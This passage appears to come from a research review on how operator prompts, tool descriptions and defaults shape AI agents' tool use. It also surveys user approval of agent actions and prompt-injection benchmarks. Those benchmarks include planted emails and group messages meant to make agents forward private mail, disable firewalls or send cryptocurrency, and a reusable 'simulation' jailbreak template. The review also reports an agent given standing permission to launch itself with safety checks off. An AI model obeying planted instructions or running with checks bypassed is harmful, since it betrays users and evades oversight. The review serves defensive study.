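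Small changes to a system prompt can have large effects on performance. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) added a few instructions about multi-turn conversations to the default prompt of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a common test of tool use. The gains matched or exceeded those that models typically got from further training by reinforcement learning. *Automated Composition of Agents* (2025) added preferences for particular tools to the system prompt of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agent's answers became more accurate and efficient. But the new prompt also included instructions to break questions into parts, avoid redundant calls and recover from errors, so the improvement can't be credited to the tool preferences.

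An instruction can also change how an agent uses a tool it would have called anyway. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether stored memories shift the settings an agent passes to its tools. The researchers also wrote system prompts that told the agent to favour or oppose each preference. One told it to take the fastest path, skip optional validation and use shallow processing. They treated the results as the limits of how far memory could push the settings, which assumes that a direct instruction has a stronger influence than memory. Settings affect the agent's exposure to attack because a single call can return many documents written by strangers. A search that returns 20 results gives the model four times as many of these documents as a search that returns five.

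### Descriptions, list order and training

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a tool's description can sway a model's choice of tool. The researchers offered models two tools that were identical except that one had an edited description. They ran every test in both orders to cancel out any effect of list position.

The edit that worked best on its own added a sentence to the tool's description saying it was the most effective tool for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". With that edit, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. With a combination of edits, including a usage example and a claim that OpenAI trusted the tool, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool 12 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used it 11 times as often. Rewriting the description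 in a professional or casual tone made little difference.

List order also strongly affected which tool the models used. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. But the added sentence had a stronger effect. GPT-4.1 called at least one of the two tools correctly in 78.9% of cases, so the edited tool accounts for nearly all of its successes, even though it was listed second half the time.

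*ToolTweak* (2025) repeated the experiment on a similar set of tasks and found that edited descriptions increased a tool's use by up to 6.5 times. Attackers can therefore craft descriptions that attract calls to tools they control. When the paper paraphrased the descriptions in neutral language beforehand, agents used the edited tools slightly less than the originals. An operator that assembles its own tool list could paraphrase descriptions in the same way.

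Faghih and colleagues' most effective sentence is in effect an instruction, and an operator could put the same words in a system prompt. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested praise that contains no instruction or checkable claim, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". In a preregistered study of two small OpenAI models, four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which the model picked the praised tool from 53% to 96% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% for GPT-5.4-mini. When the listings were identical, the models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

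The effect of listing a tool first varies by model. In Wang's earlier exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings 21% of the time, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models picked it in at least 80% of trials. An operator who reorders a tool list to steer one model could get the opposite result after switching to another.

Praise and list order had less influence when the request gave the model a clear reason to choose. Neither of Wang's two preregistered models ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much the tool was praised, and for GPT-5.4-nano the effect of list order disappeared. Numerical limits protected less against praise, which raised GPT-5.4-nano's picks of a tool whose limit was too small for the job from 16% to 51%. Many of those errors came when the model had to compare different units, such as a 300 MB file with limits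 of 5 MB and 2 GB.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, looked for preferences that nobody had deliberately planted. They assembled ten groups of five real services that do the same job, such as weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models handled every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once. For a group of K services, where the model picks service i with frequency P_i, the bias is:

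δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|

This measure is the share of picks that would have to move to make the distribution even. The researchers calculated it once for the services and once for the positions in the list, then averaged the two. The results ranged from 0.25 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so every model had substantial preferences among tools that should have been interchangeable. Most models favoured the same services.

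Similarity between the request and the service's description best predicted a model's choice, but a regression on seven features, including description length and promotional wording, explained less than 40% of the variation for any model. Training may account for some of the rest. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one service, that service's share of the model's picks rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related tendency in six open models. When asked ten times to choose a tool for a request without seeing a list, they gave the same name 61% to 78% of the time on average.

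Blankenstein and colleagues also tried three versions of the system prompt, though only on GPT-3.5, including a light rewording of the original and a version with a different structure. The new wording radically changed which tools the model picked in some groups and had a modest effect in others. GPT-3.5 is very old, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but an operator can evidently change which tools an agent uses while editing the prompt for some other reason.

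An agent's preference among equivalent services affects its exposure less than these percentages might suggest. An agent that switches from one weather service to another still reads a weather forecast, although a different company now controls the text. Exposure changes more when an agent chooses between a ticket thread and the web, or between internal documentation and a public tracker. Those tools do different things, and the task usually gives the agent some reason to prefer one. Going by Wang's results, praise and list order should have less influence on such choices.

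### A system-prompt warning that mostly failed

One experiment did test an operator's warning against a seller's sales copy. In the exploratory part of the study, Wang had five models choose between a tool with a neutral description and one with sales copy, across three types of consumer request. In one condition, the system prompt warned that some tools were commercial partners. In another, the sales copy carried a "Sponsored" label. The table gives the share of trials in which each model picked the tool with the sales copy.

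| Model | No warning or label | Warning in system prompt | "Sponsored" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 99% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 88% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 51% | 34% |

The warning had a detectable effect only on Claude, whose picks fell by 12 points to roughly an even split. That result is uncertain, partly because Wang chose the types of request where earlier runs had shown large effects. When the analysis allowed for variation between types of request, even Claude's larger response to the label was no longer clearly different from zero.

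The warning failed with four models, but it was a weak instruction because it didn't identify the commercial partners or specify what the model should do about them. Even a model that treated the warning as true would have had no basis for choosing the neutral tool. The label worked better, perhaps because it marked a particular tool at the point where the model was comparing descriptions. Wang didn't test a system prompt that named a tool and instructed the model to use it, as the context files in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment effectively did.

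### Defaults and suggestions

An operator who writes "use the help centre unless you need something else" sets a default, the option an agent follows when it has no reason to choose another. People tend to stay with defaults. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) asked whether language-model agents do so even more than people.

The experiment adapted a game that researchers had already run with human players. The player sees several baskets containing unknown numbers of prizes, pays points to reveal some of the numbers, and then picks a basket. In half of the games for this test, the player could accept a default basket straight away. People ended up with that basket in 88% of games when the game offered it as a default and 51% when it didn't. When offered the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini ended up with it essentially every time, while Claude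 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so about 90% of the time, much like people. Gemini always turned the default down at first but often picked the same basket later.

Accepting the default was usually sensible because it was the basket with the most prizes. Models that always accepted it averaged about 180 points, compared with 175 for people and 184 for perfect play. So this part of the experiment shows that the models accepted defaults, but not that doing so was a mistake.

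The results on suggestions are stronger evidence of a problem. In some games, the instructions recommended a randomly chosen basket at the start. People followed this suggestion 37% of the time, while the models followed it 62% to 99% of the time. When the suggestion came after the player had already chosen, two models followed it less often than people did. An agent receives its system prompt before it acts, so the prompt is more like the early suggestion than the late one.

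In another version of the game, the one most relevant to what an agent reads, Cherep and colleagues made it cheaper to reveal information about one randomly selected prize. People looked at that prize first in 81% of games, up from 58% without the discount. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 98%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 93% and o3-mini in 88%, though most of the other models did so less often than people. The models still responded to the nudges when they were asked to reason step by step or shown examples of human play.

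All eight models are several generations old, and they were picking baskets rather than tools. The nudges came from the game itself, not from an operator's system prompt. The results make it plausible that a mild preference in a prompt could work almost as well as a requirement with some models, but the percentages can't be assumed to apply to operators' instructions about tools.

### How far operator wording outweighs the alternatives

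An operator's instruction to use a particular, suitable tool probably affects the agent's choice more than tool descriptions or list order do. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these experiments made that comparison.

Tool descriptions and list order had their largest effects when the model had no other basis for choosing. When one tool was clearly wrong for the request, those effects could disappear entirely. An explicit instruction also gives the model a reason to choose a tool, and developers train models to treat operators' instructions as authoritative. Faghih and colleagues' results are further evidence, because a line in a tool description saying the tool should be called whenever possible almost completely overcame the effect of list order. The same line in a system prompt would probably have at least as strong an effect. Gloaguen and colleagues' results also suggest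 that instructions affect tool use, although their agents weren't choosing between tools with competing descriptions.

Wang's system-prompt warning is the main evidence that operator instructions don't automatically override promotional tool descriptions. The result may apply more to general cautions, such as "be careful with promoted tools", than to orders. For general cautions, the evidence suggests that tool descriptions influence models more than the operator's instructions do.

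The balance also depends on the tool list. If an agent has one tool for email, one for tickets and one for the web, the tools rarely overlap, so descriptions and list order have little effect, and an instruction competes mainly with the task and the model's own habits. If the agent picks from a public registry with a dozen similar search services, an instruction to "search the web" that doesn't name a service leaves that choice to the descriptions, the list order and the model's training, so the operator controls how often the agent searches but not which service's results it reads.

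The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, especially outside coding. A support agent told to read the ticket thread first will probably do so, but the number of extra reads depends on what the model does without the instruction, and that varied widely in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A more informative experiment would have the operator name one tool while a competing tool had the better description and the favoured place in the list, and would measure how much text from outsiders the agent read in each condition.

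## What studies of people show about defaults and security prompts

People make two decisions that affect how much harm an operator instruction can do. An operator chooses the instruction, often starting from someone else's template, and a user may have to approve what the agent does after it has read text written by a stranger. Economists and psychologists studied how people respond to defaults long before language models existed, and security researchers have studied how people respond to permission requests and warnings. These findings apply directly to operators and users, but much less to the agent.

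### Retirement saving and organ donation

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default in its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up and choose their contribution and investments. After that, the company automatically enrolled every new employee who didn't decline. It put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment with low returns. The range of investments and the company's matching contributions stayed the same.

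The researchers compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had been in the job for 3 to 15 months.

| | Hired before the change | Hired after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Participation across pay groups, lowest to highest | 13% to 68% | 80% to 95% |
| Average contribution of those taking part | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |

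This wasn't a randomised experiment, and the company had also dropped a one-year wait before employees could join. Madrian and Shea checked whether the wait affected participation by comparing two earlier groups that the company had never enrolled automatically. Participation was 48.7% among employees who had waited a full year and 49.4% among those who hadn't, so automatic enrolment probably explains nearly all of the increase.

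Most of the new employees also kept the default rate and fund, with about 61% contributing exactly 3%, all of it to the money market fund. Only 1% of earlier employees had chosen that combination. The default even changed the behaviour of people who would have saved anyway. If automatic enrolment had only brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of the new group would have been contributing 3%, but 65% were. The effect weakened over the first 15 months, as the share of participants who still had both the default rate and the default fund fell from 92% to 57%.

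The best-known study of defaults is Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 comparison of organ donation in European countries. Teachers of the subject often show a chart from it, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019). Where people had to register as donors, between 4% and 28% had consented. Where the law presumed consent unless someone registered an objection, the figure was between 86% and almost 100%.

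Countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be a donor. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. When there was no default and everyone had to choose, 79% agreed. Most of the gap between the two defaults therefore came from the default of not donating, which held back people who were willing to donate when asked directly.

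These figures measure consent rather than transplants. In a country that presumes consent, they include everyone who has never thought about the question, and families can still object. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations by only about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), treats presumed consent as one of many factors and stresses investment in the health care needed to recover and transplant organs. Similarly, an operator instruction could greatly change what an agent reads without causing many more compromises.

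### Why people keep a default

People may keep defaults because changing them takes effort, which can mean filling in forms and nearly always means thinking. Madrian and Shea believe that employees put off joining the old plan mainly because the decision was complicated. Their evidence is that participation rose the longer people had been at the company. But paperwork can't be the whole explanation, because in the organ donation experiment people could change their answer with one click, and consent was still about twice as high when it was the default as when refusal was.

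People may also treat a default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea found good evidence of this among employees hired before the change, whom the company never enrolled automatically. Those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund, the default for new employees, than those who had joined earlier. Inertia can't explain this, because they had to choose a fund themselves. The most plausible explanation is that they took the default as advice.

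The third explanation is that a default becomes the point from which people measure gains and losses, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Someone already enrolled in a pension sees leaving as a loss of retirement savings, while someone who isn't enrolled sees joining as a loss of take-home pay.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, from studies that compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. Defaults moved choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

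Forty-six results were significantly positive, ten were not significant, and in two the default significantly reduced the choice it was meant to encourage. The researchers estimated that about 98% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on environmental choices. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how well any particular default will work.

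To find out why some defaults have larger effects than others, two trained raters scored each study on how strongly its design suggested a recommendation, made the default feel like the status quo, and made switching difficult. Studies with higher scores for recommendation or status quo found larger effects, but the difficulty of switching made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against effort as a cause, because few of the studies varied the difficulty much. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

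*The Limits of Defaults* found that defaults had a larger effect when people decided quickly, and little or no effect when they took longer. The finding comes from four experiments and a pooled analysis that added four pilot studies.

### How far to trust the numbers

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Research on nudges has a serious problem with publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish striking results but not weak ones. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies whose average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. It combined several statistical models of which results go unpublished, and the corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

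Maier and colleagues got a less clear answer for nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group where defaults most naturally belong. The corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether these nudges had any effect. They also found large differences between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

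In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied other corrections to the same collection and also found averages near zero. But they named defaults as one of the few exceptions, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Neither group is fully independent of the original work, since Goldstein co-authored Szaszi's paper and Johnson co-authored Jachimowicz's.

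Jachimowicz and colleagues tested the default studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. Correcting for this raised their estimate to 0.80, but they warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. The stricter correction has not been applied to the default studies alone, so the true average may well be lower than 0.68. The retirement study is stronger evidence, because its gap of 49 percentage points across a whole year's new employees is far too large to be due to chance.

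In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided most of the problem of selective publication by obtaining every trial from two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of 26 published papers. In the 2022 version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

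Even these trials' results may be slightly inflated. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found signs that nudge units had reported some outcomes selectively, particularly by leaving out results opposite to the intended effect. They call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

The 1.4-point figure doesn't apply to defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the only trial that changed one. Most of the nudges they kept were reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with other people, which are closer to a note in an operator's documentation that asks developers to review their agent's permissions. Going by these trials, such a note would change the behavior of very few developers. Shipping the agent with narrower permissions would probably have a much larger effect.

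### Safe defaults and ignored warnings

Security engineers have recommended restrictive defaults for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant access, a legitimate user complains and the administrator fixes it, whereas a forgotten ban in a system that allows access by default lets the wrong people in while everything appears to work normally.

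An agent's tool list works the same way. Somebody will notice a missing tool when the agent fails at a task, but an agent with an unneeded web search tool will seem fine until it reads a hostile page. The studies of defaults add a practical reason to start with a short list, since many operators will keep whatever list they are given.

Restrictive defaults often come with requests for permission, and people pay little attention to them. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory for *Android Permissions* (2012). At the time, Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the list. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

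Browser warnings did better in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which used data from Chrome and Firefox on more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's encryption certificate, but 70% of Chrome's. So people don't ignore every warning, and the same type of warning can work much better in one product than in another. Part of the difference may come from how often people see false alarms.

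Developers take shortcuts too. For *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar, Backes and colleagues had 54 Android developers write security-related code under time pressure. Some could use only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, some only the official documentation, some only books, and some anything they liked. Compared with developers limited to the documentation, those limited to Stack Overflow wrote code that was more likely to work but significantly less secure. Of the 139 Stack Overflow discussions the participants opened, only 17% contained a secure code example.

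A developer can see immediately whether copied code works, but not whether it is secure. The same is true of a copied system prompt. If a template tells a support agent to read the whole ticket thread and search the web, the operator can check that the answers are good, but won't see in ordinary testing that the agent is more exposed to text written by strangers.

### Blocking Office macros

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would by default block macros, small programs stored inside documents, in files from the internet. Criminals had long emailed people documents with malicious macros, and Office had shown a warning with a button that enabled the macros. Under the new default, the user has to change the file's properties to run them, so Microsoft made the unsafe choice harder as well as changing the default.

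*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the security company Proofpoint, measured how attackers responded. Between October 2021 and June 2022, their use of attachments with macros fell by about 66%, while the number of campaigns using Windows shortcut files or container files, such as ISO disk images and RAR archives, rose by nearly 175%. Containers were an obvious replacement because files extracted from them often lacked the tag that Windows attaches to downloads, which Office uses to recognise files from the internet.

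The new default probably caused much of this shift, but the figures can't show how much, because there was no comparison group of attackers who faced the old default and Proofpoint counted only campaigns that its own researchers had analysed. Most of the measured fall also came before most users had the new default, since Microsoft began the change in April 2022, paused it in early July and resumed it later that month. Attackers may have switched early because Microsoft had announced its plans, including a similar change for an older type of Excel macro in October 2021. But a few large criminal groups could also have changed methods for their own reasons, with others copying them.

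Whatever its exact cause, the shift supports the assumption that attackers can switch to other routes when defenders close one. The Proofpoint figures count methods and campaigns, not victims, so they don't show whether attackers did as much damage by the new routes.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

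Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

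Anthropic used these results to justify adding "auto mode" to its own product. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) replaces most of the requests, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be in their own work. The decline within sessions is harder to explain by the test environment, which stayed the same, but the testers who saw 50 requests may have differed from those who saw fewer.

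Users also turn permission requests off. Before the change, Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

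Some OpenAI staff did much the same with Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any program it can write. One person had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with safety checks turned off for that copy. A restrictive default that constantly interrupts people may therefore leave some of them with less protection than a looser default they could tolerate.

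*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of how agents had handled users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request for approval hadn't given the user enough information to judge it. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These are counts of reports, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

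In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Heavy users probably both hear about more incidents and face more requests, so this doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

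The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests, sometimes because they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

Code review shows a similar but smaller change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and later decisions on code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the evidence better than trust alone, though some reviewers may have learned, correctly, which submissions they could trust.

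Approval requests also come late. Claude Code reads files in a project without asking, so the user typically sees a request only after the agent has read any text an attacker has planted there. Rejecting the command can prevent damage, but it doesn't reduce the agent's exposure to that text.

Approval prompts may provide little protection, as the invented coding agent from the worked example shows. Telling it to check the issue tracker raised expected compromises from 0.025 to 0.081 per 1,000 sessions. If every compromise required the user to approve one dangerous command, a user who rejected 13.6% of such commands would lower the rate to 0.070, and one who rejected 5% would lower it to 0.077. The user would have to reject about 69% to cancel out the increase.

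### What carries over to agents, operators and users

An agent told to read the ticket thread first does so because its developer trained it to follow operators' instructions. Of the explanations for why people keep defaults, only one has a close parallel in agents, which is that people take the default as a recommendation. Both the employee and the model treat the wording as a sign of what someone in authority wants, but the model's training pushes it to comply, while the employee is free to ignore the company's choice of fund. The other explanations don't apply, because an agent doesn't put off decisions to avoid tedious forms and has no savings to lose.

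Experiments on language models have shown that some accept defaults and suggestions more readily than people do. The 27-percentage-point effect in Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis comes from studies of people, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many extra threads an agent will open, and it shouldn't go into the expected-harm formula.

Many of the automatically enrolled employees eventually changed their contributions or investments, but an agent with no memory of earlier sessions reads the same system prompt each time, so it will probably keep following an instruction until somebody edits it. A single line in a prompt also applies to every session the operator runs, whereas a default that 60% of employees keep leaves 40% who do something else.

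The human studies fit the operator who writes that line much better, because the operator is a person. Someone who deploys an agent from a vendor's template gets a default that takes effort to change, looks like expert advice and appears to work. Operators in a hurry may be especially likely to accept it, if the results on decision time apply to them.

Operators may also keep the risky parts of a template while changing the rest. In Madrian and Shea's study, even employees who had changed some part of the default were about five times as likely as earlier employees to have all their money in the money market fund. An operator might similarly change a template's product names and tone but leave in "always search the web before you answer". This is an inference from studies of savers and app developers, not operators, and professionals with a security team may behave differently. But attackers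 have already exploited agent workflows that projects copied from templates.

Vendors who publish templates are therefore in much the same position as the employer that chose the 3% contribution. If a template started with few tools and no instruction to read outsiders' text, each operator would have to add what its product needs. Some would add too much, but they would at least have chosen to.

Users who approve an agent's requests are doing almost the same thing as the people who installed Android apps or clicked through browser warnings. Rejection rates vary here too. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. This shows that people read some requests closely enough to refuse them, but not that they would spot an attack in a plan, since some of the rejections must be ordinary disagreements about the task. If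 a shop's agent asks before every email, staff will probably approve by reflex. They have a better chance of catching a planted instruction if the agent asks only before unusual refunds, and if the request shows the amount, the order and the message that prompted it.

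## Tests of how easily agents are hijacked through each surface

Users approve nearly everything their agents ask to do, so security depends heavily on whether the model ignores planted instructions. Researchers test this by writing attacks, putting them where an agent is likely to find them, and counting how many work. In three large tests from 2026, the success rate varied widely with the surface, the model, and the harness running the model.

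These tests mainly estimate how easily an agent is hijacked when it encounters an attack, not how likely it is to encounter one, because the researchers planted an attack every time. They also didn't vary the operator's instructions about which tools to use.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 AI models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Each of the 41 scenarios started partway through a conversation, and the competitor wrote part of the outside content in it. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the competitor writes the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The text has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read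 and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it.

Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that called tools such as email or shopping services, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% against coding agents. With so many attempts, these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but the type of agent may not have caused them. The three groups of scenarios had different attacker goals, some presumably harder to achieve than others, and competitors chose which to attack. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training.

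The order of the surfaces also depends on the model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% overall, but they succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, at 16.2% and 8.9%. An operator therefore can't assume that moving an agent from tool use to computer use, or the reverse, will make it safer.

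The percentages also depend on what counts as an attempt. Competitors could revise an attack after seeing the response, and every failed draft lowered the average success rate. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked at least once, success rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL. One template, which described the model as being in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with a collection of proven attacks could therefore do much better than the competition's averages. However, competitors saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages an outside attacker would rarely have.

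### One live agent, seven surfaces

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked a single agent through many surfaces. They installed OpenClaw on a server and gave it working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. Each of the 169 test cases combined a surface, a way of presenting the attack, and one of five goals, such as forwarding private emails, turning off the firewall or sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved.

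Zhao and colleagues ran every case with five models. The table combines the three chat services. "Gist" is a public page for sharing text on GitHub.

| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Repository links (4) | Gist page (50) | All cases (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
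| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |

Email, local documents and Gist pages are the fairest surfaces to compare, because the tests on all three presented the same five goals in the same ten ways. GLM-5 carried out half of the attacks in local documents and none of those on Gist pages. The model may trust a file on its own machine more than a web page, although the agent's task also differed between surfaces.

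Attacks through group chat succeeded every time, at least partly because of how OpenClaw works. The harness passes group messages to the model under the role "user", the same role it uses for the owner's requests, while tool results get a separate label. Even a stranger who couldn't message the agent privately could give it orders in a group. Claude Opus 4.6 had only 18 failures in the whole test, and 15 of them came through group chat. Changing the harness might prevent many of these failures without any improvement in the model.

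The results for repository links are much less certain because there were only four cases. All four attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. The attack also worked differently. The harmful behaviour was in code that the agent fetched, installed or imported, so an agent could cause harm by running it without obeying any written instruction.

### How instructions change an agent's overall rate

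The totals in the last column of the table depend on how many cases Zhao and colleagues wrote for each surface. An operator's instructions would produce a different mix. If one operator tells OpenClaw to search the web before doing anything else, then of every 100 planted texts the agent reads, 70 might be on web pages, 20 in emails and 10 in local documents. If a second operator tells it to start with the handoff notes in its project folder, 70 might be in local documents and only 10 on web pages.

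These mixes are invented, and they leave out group chat and repository links. Applying them to the LivePI rates, with Gist standing in for the web, gives the following overall success rates:

| Model | "Search the web first" | "Read the handoff notes first" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.4% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 25.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.4% | 9.6% |
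| GLM-5 | 6.2% | 36.2% |

With GPT-5.3-Codex, the second instruction nearly quadruples the rate for the same attacks. GLM-5 is safer than Gemini when the agent starts with the web, but less safe when it starts with the notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the choice between these two instructions makes no difference.

If one in ten planted texts arrived through group chat and the rest stayed in the same proportions across the other surfaces, Claude's hijack rate would rise from 0.4% to 10.4% with either instruction.

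The table gives the success rate per planted text, so it doesn't show which instruction leads to more compromises. That also depends on how often the agent reads planted text, and getting a file into someone's project folder is usually harder than publishing a web page. Suppose the two mixes describe everything GPT-5.3-Codex reads, and one in 1,000 web pages and emails contains an attack but only one in 10,000 local documents does. The operator should then expect 4.3 compromises per 100,000 reads with the web-first instruction and 6.4 with the notes-first instruction.

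Even that order could be wrong, because GPT-5.3-Codex resisted all 50 Gist attacks, a result compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. At 7%, the web-first agent would be compromised 9.2 times and the notes-first agent 7.1 times. An operator choosing between two surfaces may therefore need far more than 50 test cases on each, especially if the agent reads one of them often.

### Longer tasks in a terminal

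To test agents in *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 multi-step tasks, including fixing bugs, installing dependencies and writing documentation. They also wrote 56 attacks and planted them in places such as files, configuration settings and terminal output. Each agent worked in an isolated container through a simple harness that ran one shell command per turn.

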